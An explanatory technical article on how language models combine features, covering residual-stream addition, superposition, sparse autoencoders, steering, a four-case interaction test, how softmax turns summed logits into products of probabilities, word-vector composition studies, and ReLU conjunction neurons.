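# Feature composition in language models: when combined concepts intersect and when they add

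## What it means for features to add or to intersect

Feature composition is how a language model combines several concepts into one behaviour. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It computes long lists of numbers to get from the text to the probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who study these numbers, usually describe each list as a sum of vectors, one for each concept, and call the concepts features. A feature may be a property of the text so far, such as being in Arabic script, or of the coming output, such as being the name of a capital.

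Several features together often produce narrower behaviour than the word "sum" suggests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a more interpretable stand-in for the model, they found one group of features for Texas and another that favoured names of capitals, both feeding a group that favoured "Austin". They then intervened on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento".

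If the model simply mixed the associations of Texas (Houston, cattle, the Alamo) with those of a capital (Paris, Sacramento), "Houston" and "Paris" would be about as good as "Austin". Instead, the model favors the one item that is both Texan and a capital. This case is a hand-picked success, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the same prompt also showed some "shortcut" reasoning beside the two-step route. Still, the question of why the model favors the intersection is a general one, and answering it starts with where the sum comes from.

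### A state built by addition

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process it within a position. Both read from the stream and add their output to it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At the end, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum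 of the results.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in such a space. If two features are active with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their directions are *W*₁ and *W*₂, the model's state contains *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂. The paper adds that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. A model may need several layers of computation to detect that a text concerns Texas, but it then represents the result by adding a vector. This linear description does not specify how later layers use that vector.

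A model can benefit from representing far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out this noise.

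Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions a model needs to represent *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. If each feature must be recovered by a fixed linear probe (a vector whose inner product with the activations gives the feature's strength, within a small error), about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and the minimum is nearly as large. A nonlinear decoder needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). With linear probes, then, a model can store many more features with few extra dimensions, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions required. In their framework, the vectors for different features need not be nearly perpendicular, contrary to a common assumption. The vectors for "cat" and "happy" can overlap considerably, provided that the probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the vector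 for "happy" and the probe for "happy" is perpendicular to the vector for "cat".

None of this says which directions a given model uses. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the activation vector **x** becomes approximately

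**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction from the dictionary and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that most strengths are zero for any one input. The units of the dictionary go by the name of latents here, because a latent may or may not match a single feature of the model.

Bricken and colleagues applied dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. To check that the latent also influenced the output, they fixed it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers. When they fixed latents in this way, the text the model generated matched their interpretations of those latents. This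 kind of intervention is called steering. The experimenter adds a direction to the activations, or holds a latent at a chosen value, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Swapping Texas for California was also steering, applied to two groups of features at once.

### How well the linear picture holds

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify tools such as SAEs and steering, without testing it.

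The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, has known counterexamples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls an ambitious form of it "almost certainly false" for transformers, while granting that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. The weak version holds only that some features are linear directions. Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could refute this version, and that success with one feature is no evidence about the next. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

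Whether features add or intersect can depend entirely on how they are defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. On the same boards, probes that classified stones as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

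Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched SAE dictionaries for groups of latents that together span a small subspace, and looked for shapes that no rotation breaks up into independent features or into features that never occur together. In the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months. Engels and colleagues still write the model's state as a sum, but with a small subspace for each feature instead of a single line. Each concept can therefore no longer be treated as a switch with its own independent direction. For example, adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a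 vector that points roughly towards Tuesday, so the sum does not represent both days.

### Three meanings of "sum"

Much of the confusion about composition comes from conflating claims that sound alike. Researchers who say that features add may mean that the vectors add. This claim is about the model's internal state, and it is true by construction for whatever the layers write into the residual stream.

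They may also mean that the effects add, so that if one feature raises some measured quantity by 3 and another raises it by 5, the two together raise it by 8. Adding the vectors does not guarantee this. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, it nearly holds for logits, because the path from the latents to the logits is linear apart from a rescaling step. Deeper models have nonlinear layers between the two. Additive logits may be too coarse even in the small model. Bricken and colleagues found latents specific to the word "the" in physics text, and they suspect that a model with separate features for "the" and for physics could not make such sharp predictions.

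The remaining meaning concerns the set of things a concept applies to, which philosophers call its extension. The extension of "red" is the set of red things. Pooling the extensions of "red" and "square" gives their union, the set of things that are red or square. The expectation of a mixture relies on this meaning, which does not follow from the other two.

Take twelve tiles, of which six are red, four are square and two are both. Pooling the extensions gives eight tiles. But a description that lists both properties, "red" and "square", fits only two. Adding a property to a description can never enlarge the set of things that fit it, and usually shrinks it. In symbols, if *E*(*P*) is the set of things that have every property in the list *P*, then

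*E*(*P* ∪ *Q*) = *E*(*P*) ∩ *E*(*Q*)

so that a union of properties corresponds to an intersection of extensions.

The distinction clears up a phrase that could mislead. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write that the sum of two vectors represents "something like the union of the features" that each of them encodes. The union here is a union of features, hence of properties. In their example, adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector describes a scene with a duck and a capybara in it, and fewer scenes contain both animals than contain either. (The sum does not record which animal is perched on which; that is the problem of binding.)

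A sum of vectors is therefore compatible with an intersection of meanings, but this argument doesn't show that the model treats the sum as an intersection. Some later part of the network could respond whenever either feature is present, treating the same sum as an "or". Finding out what the model does with the sum requires an experiment and a way to measure the result.

### A test with four cases

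Take two features, each of which can be off (0) or on (1), and choose one number with which to measure behaviour, such as the logit of "Austin" or the probability of a refusal. This number is the readout; call it *f*. There are four combinations to run, and from the four results one computes

*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0)

The first feature alone changes the readout by *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0), and the second alone changes it by *f*(0,1) − *f*(0,0). If the effects add, switching on both features should change the readout by the sum of these amounts. The interaction, given by the expression above, is the actual change minus this predicted change. The table gives the interaction for an additive effect, for the logical operations AND and OR, and for exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two features is on.

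| Pattern | *f*(0,0) | *f*(1,0) | *f*(0,1) | *f*(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| AND (intersection) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR (union) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

Othello gives a natural example of the last row. A stone is white if it is mine and White is to move, or if it is yours and Black is to move. "White" is therefore the exclusive or of "mine" and "Black to move", which no weighted sum of those two features can reproduce. This is consistent with the poor scores of the probes for colour.

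The values 1, −1 and −2 apply when each readout is either 0 or 1. On a graded scale, both the sign and the size of the interaction matter. For example, results of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, in the order of the table, give an interaction of 0.5, which indicates a tendency towards AND. Identifying a pattern requires all four results, because different patterns can have the same interaction. "The first feature without the second" also gives −1, and "neither feature" gives 1, the same as AND.

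The choice of readout matters even more. Suppose each city gets one point for being in Texas when the Texas feature is on, and one point for being a state capital when the capital feature is on. Austin's score is 0 with neither feature on, 1 with either feature alone, and 2 with both, so the interaction is 0. Aரsecond readout is 1 if Austin scores higher than every other city, and 0 otherwise. Austin ties with Houston when only the Texas feature is on, and with Sacramento when only the capital feature is on. It leads alone only when both are on, so the interaction is 1, even though the points are added in the same way. Logits and probabilities can also give different interactions, because softmax turns the addition of scores into a multiplication of probabilities.

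If the readout is whether the model answers "Austin", the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku fill three of the four cells. The model answers "Austin" with both groups of features intact, but not with either one suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed only one group at a time, so the result with both suppressed is a guess. If that answer is not "Austin" either, the interaction is 1. Their suppression also went further than removing the features, because they set them to a negative multiple of their original values. A readout that records only the winning answer would give the same four results whether the two groups just add to the score of "Austin" or an intermediate unit responds only when both are present.

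## Adding vectors before a softmax multiplies probabilities

In the simpler case, no unit has to detect the combination of features. If each feature adds to the scores of the words that suit it, the softmax is enough to favour words that suit both, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

Suppose that the logits are a linear function of the activations. Each word *w* then has a fixed vector **u**(*w*), and its logit in state **h** is the inner product **u**(*w*) · **h**. (A real model scores tokens, but whole words make easier examples.) Call the logit in some base state *z*(*w*). Adding a vector **v**₁ to the state changes the logit by *s*₁(*w*) = **u**(*w*) · **v**₁, and adding **v**₂ changes it by *s*₂(*w*). If *Z* stands for the total by which softmax divides in each case, the probabilities with neither vector, with each vector alone and with both are

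*p*₀(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*)) / *Z*₀

*p*₁(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*) + *s*₁(*w*)) / *Z*₁

*p*₂(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*) + *s*₂(*w*)) / *Z*₂

*p*₁₂(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*) + *s*₁(*w*) + *s*₂(*w*)) / *Z*₁₂

Comparing the first two lines shows what **v**₁ does: it multiplies the probability of each word by exp(*s*₁(*w*)), after which a common factor brings the total back to 1. The second vector does the same with exp(*s*₂(*w*)). With both vectors present, each word receives both multipliers, so that

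*p*₁₂(*w*) ∝ *p*₁(*w*) *p*₂(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every word". The division by *p*₀ is there because *p*₁ and *p*₂ both contain the preferences of the base state, and a plain product would count those preferences twice.

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a training target. The paper starts with several fine-tuned versions of a model, each with its own behaviour, and trains a combined version to match a target distribution. The target's log-probabilities are log *p*₀ plus the sum of the differences log *p*ₖ − log *p*₀, each weighted by the strength of behaviour *k*. For two behaviours at full strength, the target is *p*₁*p*₂/*p*₀. The researchers chose this formula to define a good combination, so its use here isn't evidence that models combine behaviours this way without being trained to.

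The general idea is older. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, compared two ways of combining simple probability models, which he called experts. A mixture takes a weighted average of their distributions and can't be sharper than the experts it contains. A product multiplies the distributions and rescales the result, which can be much sharper because each expert can enforce a different constraint. In a model of sentences, one expert might enforce tense agreement and another number agreement between subject and verb. One slow way to sample from a product is to draw a sample from each expert independently and keep the result only when all the samples are identical.

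### Five words

Suppose the vocabulary has five words (Austin, Houston, Sacramento, San Diego and banana), all with logit 0 in the base state. A "Texas" vector adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Houston. A "capital" vector adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Sacramento. Adding both vectors gives Austin a logit of 4 and Houston and Sacramento a logit of 2, while the other two words stay at 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(4) is about 54.6, the probability of Austin is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 7.4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.76. The table compares this with the result of averaging the two separate distributions, using rounded values.

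| Word | Neither | "Texas" | "capital" | Vectors added | Distributions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Houston | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Sacramento | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| San Diego | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| banana | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Averaging leaves Austin at 0.42, the same as with either vector alone. Adding the vectors raises it to 0.76 and lowers the probability of every other word, including Houston and Sacramento, which each match one of the concepts. Hinton says this sharpening can occur even when each expert wastes a lot of probability, provided that different experts waste it in different places. Here, the "Texas" vector puts 0.42 on Houston and the "capital" vector puts 0.42 on Sacramento, but neither vector promotes the other's wrong word.

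The "Texas" vector can rule out words even though it only promotes Texan cities, because softmax ignores any amount added to all the logits alike. Raising the logits of Austin and Houston by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering those of the other three words by 2. A vector that promotes some words therefore penalizes all the rest by the same amount, and adding two vectors adds their penalties.

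### Intersection, union and the size of the coefficients

If we replace "capital" with a "California" vector, which adds 2 to the logits of Sacramento and San Diego, then adding it to "Texas" gives all four cities a logit of 2 and leaves banana at 0. Each city then has a probability of 0.24, and banana has 0.03. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the result now looks like a union of places in Texas and places in California.

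Both outcomes occur because the sum raises a word's score for each concept it matches. If some word matches both concepts, it scores higher than the words that match one, and the result is an intersection. If no word matches both, the words that match one share the top score, and the result is a union. In this five-word vocabulary, the union is hard to distinguish from an average of the two distributions, which would give each city 0.24 and banana 0.06. The difference is clearer with 1,000 words, where "Texas" alone raises Austin from 0.0010 to 0.0073. Adding "California" lowers it only to 0.0072, whereas averaging the distributions would lower it to 0.0041.

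A word that matches both concepts can rank first and still have little of the probability. With a boost of 2 for each concept, it is about 7.4 times as probable as a word that matches one. If the vocabulary contained 99 other Texan towns and 49 other state capitals, Austin would still come first, but with less than 5% of the probability. It would be more probable than those 148 words combined only if the boost exceeded log 148, which is about 5. Whether an additive mechanism gives one word most of the probability therefore depends on how strong the features are relative to the number of words that match just one of them. The features' strength relative to each other also matters. If "Texas" adds 4 and "capital" adds 1, Austin gets 0.71, Houston 0.26 and Sacramento 0.01, so the weaker feature does little more than separate the words that match the stronger one.

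Multiplying both vectors by a common coefficient sharpens an intersection. For "Texas" and "capital" in the five-word vocabulary, Austin has a probability of 0.50 at half strength, 0.76 at full strength and 0.96 at double strength. Houston's probability rises from 0.20 at a coefficient of 0 to a peak of about 0.21 at 0.17, then falls to 0.10 at full strength and 0.02 at double strength.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that such a bump is the normal case in a simplified model whose logits are linear in a vector representing the context, and which exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training data. Their steering vector is the average context vector for a set of contexts that express a concept minus the average for a set that do not. Adding it with coefficient α multiplies the probability of each token *w* by exp(α*M*(*w*)),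 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Here *M*(*w*) is the average log-probability of *w* in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second. As α grows, the target-concept tokens with the highest *M* keep gaining probability, and in the limit they take all of it. Most other tokens rise, peak and decline, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. They checked these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones.

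Their analysis assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept and every context expresses exactly one, so it doesn't cover a case like Austin. But the multiplier exp(α*M*(*w*)) still applies, because the sum of two steering vectors is itself a vector. The multiplier also implies that a union is fragile, since a large coefficient turns a small difference in strength into a clear preference for one of the two states. If "Texas" added 2.2 instead of 2, Austin would be 1.2 times as probable as Sacramento in the combination with "California". Multiplying both vectors by 10 would raise the ratio to 7.4.

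### The same effect on five scales

The next table applies the four-case test from the previous section to a mechanism whose workings are fully known. It gives the results for Austin with "Texas" and "capital", using five readouts. The interactions are calculated from unrounded values.

| Readout for Austin | Neither | "Texas" | "capital" | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
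| Logit minus Houston's logit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Log-probability | −1.61 | −0.88 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Log-odds against all other words | −1.39 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 1.18 | 0.48 |

The mechanism is the same in every row, but the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. On the logit scale the effects add exactly, so the interaction is zero. On the probability scale it is positive, which an experimenter might report as a tendency towards AND. On the log-probability scale it is negative, because the total *Z* also depends on which vectors are present and doesn't grow additively.

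The sign of the interaction can mislead in other ways. San Diego matches neither concept, but its probabilities (0.20, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.01) also give a positive interaction of 0.10. Two vectors that each add 4 to Austin's logit and nothing to any other word's give Austin probabilities of 0.20, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.999. The interaction is −0.66, which resembles OR, because Austin's probability can rise only slightly after the first vector is added.

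The log-odds of one word against another are additive because they equal the difference between the two logits, in which the total *Z* cancels, but the log-odds of Austin against all other words are not additive, because the vectors affect those other words differently. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) considers just two alternatives, a concept and its opposite, and derives that steering with magnitude *m* adds an amount proportional to *m* to the concept's log-odds. The derivation assumes that concept directions are nearly perpendicular and that the directions for reading and writing the concept line up. Even then, the effect on the concept's probability is not additive, since it is largest when the probability is near one half and shrinks towards 0 or 1.

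The logit difference is therefore more informative than the probabilities about whether features interact inside a model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* bases its measurements on answer-token logits, taken with and without the steering vector. Probabilities remain the right scale for predicting what the model will output.

### Word vectors and the AND function

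Language researchers first applied the product argument to word vectors, a decade before researchers began steering large models. The earliest word vectors were counts of how often a word occurred near other words. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (Kartsaklis, 2014) gives the example of a vector for "cat" of (15, 7, 0, 22), where "cat" occurred 15 times near "cute", 7 times near "sleep", never near "finance" and 22 times near "milk". Adding two such vectors gives something like a union of their features, because a high count for either word makes the sum high. Multiplying them entry by entry is closer to an intersection, because a zero for either word makes the product zero.

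Addition is OR-like on that kind of vector, but it became AND-like when word vectors moved to a logarithmic scale. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) worked with the Skip-gram model, a shallow network that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. In its basic form, the probability of a neighbouring word is a softmax over inner products, as in the derivation above. (The base state is the zero vector, which makes every neighbour equally likely, so the division by *p*₀ drops out.) Mikolov and colleagues reasoned that a word's vector represents the logarithm of a distribution over contexts, so the sum of two vectors represents the product of two distributions. The product "works here as the AND function", because a word gets a high probability only if both vectors assign it one. If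 "Volga River" often appears in the same sentences as "Russian" and "river", the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" should be close to the vector for "Volga River".

Their evidence was a table of five sums, each with its four nearest neighbours. "Vietnam" plus "capital" gave Hanoi, followed by Ho Chi Minh City. "Czech" plus "currency" gave koruna, and "French" plus "actress" gave Juliette Binoche and three other French names. But the nearest neighbour of "Russian" plus "river" was Moscow, with Volga River second. Moscow is Russian but not a river, so the main example is an imperfect intersection. Mikolov and colleagues reported no accuracy for sums of this kind. They also noted that addition ignores word order and that no blend of "Boston" and "Globe" yields the newspaper, so they gave such phrases their own vectors.

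### When the product is the right answer

Adding vectors before a softmax always multiplies their distributions, but the product doesn't necessarily match what people write when both concepts apply. Researchers have done a good deal of theoretical work to find out when it does.

*The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) proves an upper bound on the error, even with unlimited text, of estimating a two-word phrase's vector by averaging the vectors of its words. Such estimates are useful because most two-word phrases are too rare for reliable statistics. In the 100 million words of the British National Corpus, about 16,000 words occur more than 200 times, but only 46,000 of the 256 million possible pairs of these words do. The bound is tighter the more exclusively the two words occur together. In their explanation, each word's vector has a part for the contexts it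 shares with the other word and a part for its remaining contexts. Averaging reinforces the shared part, while the remaining parts are nearly independent and tend to cancel. The bound holds only if the vectors record probabilities through a function that is steep near zero and grows slowly for large values, as the logarithm does.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, looked for exact conditions. Their starting point is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *a* and a context word *c* occur together with how often they would by chance:

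PMI(*a*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *c*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*c*)) ]

Earlier work had shown that the inner product of a word's vector and a context word's vector, if training succeeds fully, equals their PMI minus a constant set by the training procedure. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes out the case of two words *a* and *b*:

PMI({*a*, *b*}, *c*) = PMI(*a*, *c*) + PMI(*b*, *c*) + Δ(*c*)

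Δ(*c*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b* | *c*) / (*p*(*a* | *c*) *p*(*b* | *c*)) ] − log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

The left-hand side of the first line is the value observed in the text for *c* when both words are present, and the two PMI terms add up to the value predicted by summing the vectors. Δ is the interaction, in the sense of the four-case test, because PMI is zero when neither word is given. Its first term is zero if *a* and *b* are independent given *c*, meaning that once *c* is known to be nearby, the presence of *a* doesn't change the probability of *b*. Its second term is zero if *a* and *b* are independent overall. But the second term is the same for every *c*, and adding a constant to every input doesn't change the softmax output, so only independence given *c* matters for predicting the surrounding words.

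The product formula is therefore the standard statistical way to combine two clues about an unknown word when the clues are independent given the answer. When they are not, the product counts the same evidence twice. For example, a "Lone Star State" vector might add 2 to the logits of Austin and Houston, just as "Texas" does. Adding it to "Texas" would raise the combined probability of the two cities from 0.83 to 0.97, even though both vectors convey the same fact.

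Allen and Hospedales make further assumptions to show that a sum of two word vectors equals a third word's vector. The third word must paraphrase the pair, meaning that it occurs among the same context words as the pair does when its two words appear together, as "king" might for "man" and "royal". The error terms for both kinds of dependence must also be small. In trained vectors, the constant adds a further error with each extra word in the sum. A sum can also land near a word that doesn't paraphrase the summed words, because errors can cancel.

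Tian and colleagues (2015) compose two words by averaging their vectors, whereas Allen and Hospedales (2019) add them. This is why the first result favours words that tend to occur together and the second favours independent words. If two words only ever occurred side by side, their contexts and that of the phrase would be nearly the same, so the average would be right and the sum would be twice as long as it should be. If the words are independent, the sum is right and the average is half as long as it should be. After a softmax, averaging the vectors gives the square root of the product of each word's two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. In the five-word example, this gives Austin 0.50, compared with 0.76 from the full sum and 0.42 from averaging the distributions.

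Real text does not meet the conditions well. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, computed the error terms from 100 million characters of Wikipedia. They were testing Allen and Hospedales's explanation of analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen", which requires the pair {king, woman} to paraphrase {man, queen}. Only 16% of the relevant pairs ever occurred together within a five-word window. For those that did, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased the first pair. The pair that the analogy needed ranked, on average, between 700,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the type of analogy. The errors from dependence were at least three times as large as the paraphrase errors in every category.

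Sparse counts probably inflate those errors, because Fournier and Dunbar had to substitute a large fixed value wherever a count of zero made a logarithm infinite. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus big enough to avoid such zeros. Fournier and Dunbar reply that the word vectors were trained on the same sparse text and still did as well on analogies as expected. Their result undermines the account of analogies more than it does the identity for sums, which is true by definition. For sums, it shows that the dependence terms can't be assumed to be small.

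### Tests of AND, OR and NOT

Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, asked which operations on word vectors correspond to AND, OR and NOT. For AND, they adopted the independence conditions of Allen and Hospedales, which lead to a sum of the two vectors. For OR, they assumed that the combined word occurs wherever either word does, so that the probabilities of the two words add up. If all PMI values are close to zero, this gives an average of the two vectors, weighted by word frequency. They defined NOT within a category, since the opposite of "mother" may be "father" or "daughter", and derived that a word and its opposite lie in opposite directions from the category's average.

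They also found that the constants Allen and Hospedales had set aside were too large to ignore. Subtracting the frequency-weighted average of all word vectors removes most of the error they cause. They ran their AND tests with and without this centring. The vectors came from Skip-gram and GloVe, a similar method, both trained on about 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and from the first layer of BERT, an early transformer.

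In one AND test, Naito and colleagues replaced phrases such as "card game" with a single token, trained a vector for that token, and checked how high it ranked among all words by similarity to "card" plus "game". With centring, the right phrase ranked in the top 10 for Skip-gram 1.7 times as often as without it, and in the top 100 for GloVe 3.5 times as often. Another test, closer to the Austin case, checked whether "Thailand" plus "capital" gives "Bangkok". The score was the mean of 1/rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first. Centring raised it from 0.028 to 0.071 for Skip-gram, from 0.067 to 0.078 for GloVe and from 0.036 to 0.062 for BERT. These scores are low, since a word that always ranked thirteenth would score about 0.077. Adding word vectors does move towards the intersection, but it gets there less often than the few sums in the 2013 table suggested.

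The OR tests came out far better on artificial words than on natural ones, such as "electronics" for "computer or phone". Naito and colleagues made 500 artificial words by picking two words at random, such as "apple" and "banana", and adding a second copy of the corpus in which one new token replaced both. The weighted average of the original two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the new token's vector for Skip-gram and 0.91 for GloVe (1 means the same direction), and the new token was almost always the closest of 2 million words. For natural nouns from the dictionary WordNet, the similarity was 0.39 for Skip-gram, against 0.20 for a word chosen at random. The evidence for NOT is a single plot of the numbers from −9 to 9, in which 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of the centre when the category is the positive numbers and on the same side when it includes the negative ones.

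Cosine similarity compares only directions, so the tests can't always distinguish AND from OR. If two words are equally frequent, their sum (the AND vector) and their average (the OR vector) differ only in length, so their cosine similarity is 1. The two operations differ in effect only when something like a softmax uses the length. For very short vectors, exponentiating is nearly the same as adding 1, so averaging the vectors gives almost the same probabilities as averaging the distributions. If "Texas" and "capital" each added 0.2 instead of 2, averaging the vectors would give Austin a probability of 0.225, and averaging the distributions would give 0.224. The OR formula holds in this regime, where all PMI values are near zero. As the vectors grow longer, their combined direction stays the same but its effect shifts from OR towards AND.

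### What changes in a transformer

The derivation requires logits to be linear in the activations, which is not quite true in most transformers. Just before computing the logits, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its length. Each added vector also lengthens the stream, so the division weakens everything else in it.

Normalisation has little effect when the feature vectors are short compared with the base state. Suppose the base state has length 10, two feature vectors each have length 3, and all three are perpendicular. The combined length is 10.4 with one feature and 10.9 with both. If each feature would add 2 to Austin's logit without the lengthening, and the base state contributes nothing to it, one feature now adds 1.92 and both add 3.68, compared with 3.83 if their separate effects simply summed. The interaction on the logit scale is therefore −0.15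 rather than 0. With feature vectors as long as the base state, it is −0.52. Normalisation scales all the logits by a common factor, so Austin still comes first, but the distribution is flatter than the product formula predicts. The normalised vector has the same length however large the coefficient is, so the logits level off as the coefficient grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore derive a separate limit for large coefficients in real transformers.

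More seriously, the derivation covers only directions that later layers leave unchanged. Experimenters usually add their vectors in the middle of the network, where later attention and MLP layers can still change them. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares the average shifts that trained steering vectors cause at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors added at most layers caused similar shifts, but a vector added at the last layer caused a qualitatively different one. The direct path from vector to logits, which the product formula describes, therefore appears to be the exception.

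The formula still holds after later layers transform each vector, provided that the change from both together equals the sum of the separate changes. The logits then add as before, and only the multipliers are different. Kunda and colleagues give a way to bound the departure from additivity. They treat the activations at a layer as a function of the strengths of the behaviours being combined, and approximate that function by extrapolating in a straight line from zero strength. The error is at most a constant times the square of the strengths, and the constant depends on the function's second derivatives. Doubling all the strengths can therefore quadruple the bound. Only the second derivatives that involve two different strengths matter for composition. Integrating one of these over both strengths from 0 to 1 gives exactly the interaction in the four-case test. The merging method that Kunda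 and colleagues propose includes a correction for each set of two or more behaviours. Each correction is multiplied by the product of the strengths in its set, so it is zero unless all the behaviours in the set are active.

A logit difference can test the additive account. Switching on "capital" should change the log-odds of Austin against Houston by the same amount whether or not "Texas" is on, apart from the effect of normalisation. Any other difference between the amounts means that some layer has responded to the pair. In the Dallas prompt, this could happen in the group of features that favoured "Austin".

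## How transformer layers detect that two features are present together

A layer can respond to a pair of features only if it does more than add up their separate contributions. MLP and attention layers both do. In an MLP layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

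### A neuron with a threshold

Suppose a neuron takes the strengths *a* and *b* of two features as inputs, each with a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

| *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For binary inputs, this is exactly logical AND, as Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The interaction in the four-case test is then 1. The neuron is the smallest example of a conjunction feature, which is active only when two or more other features are active together. If the neuron's output raises the logit of "Austin", the two features together add something to that logit that neither adds alone.

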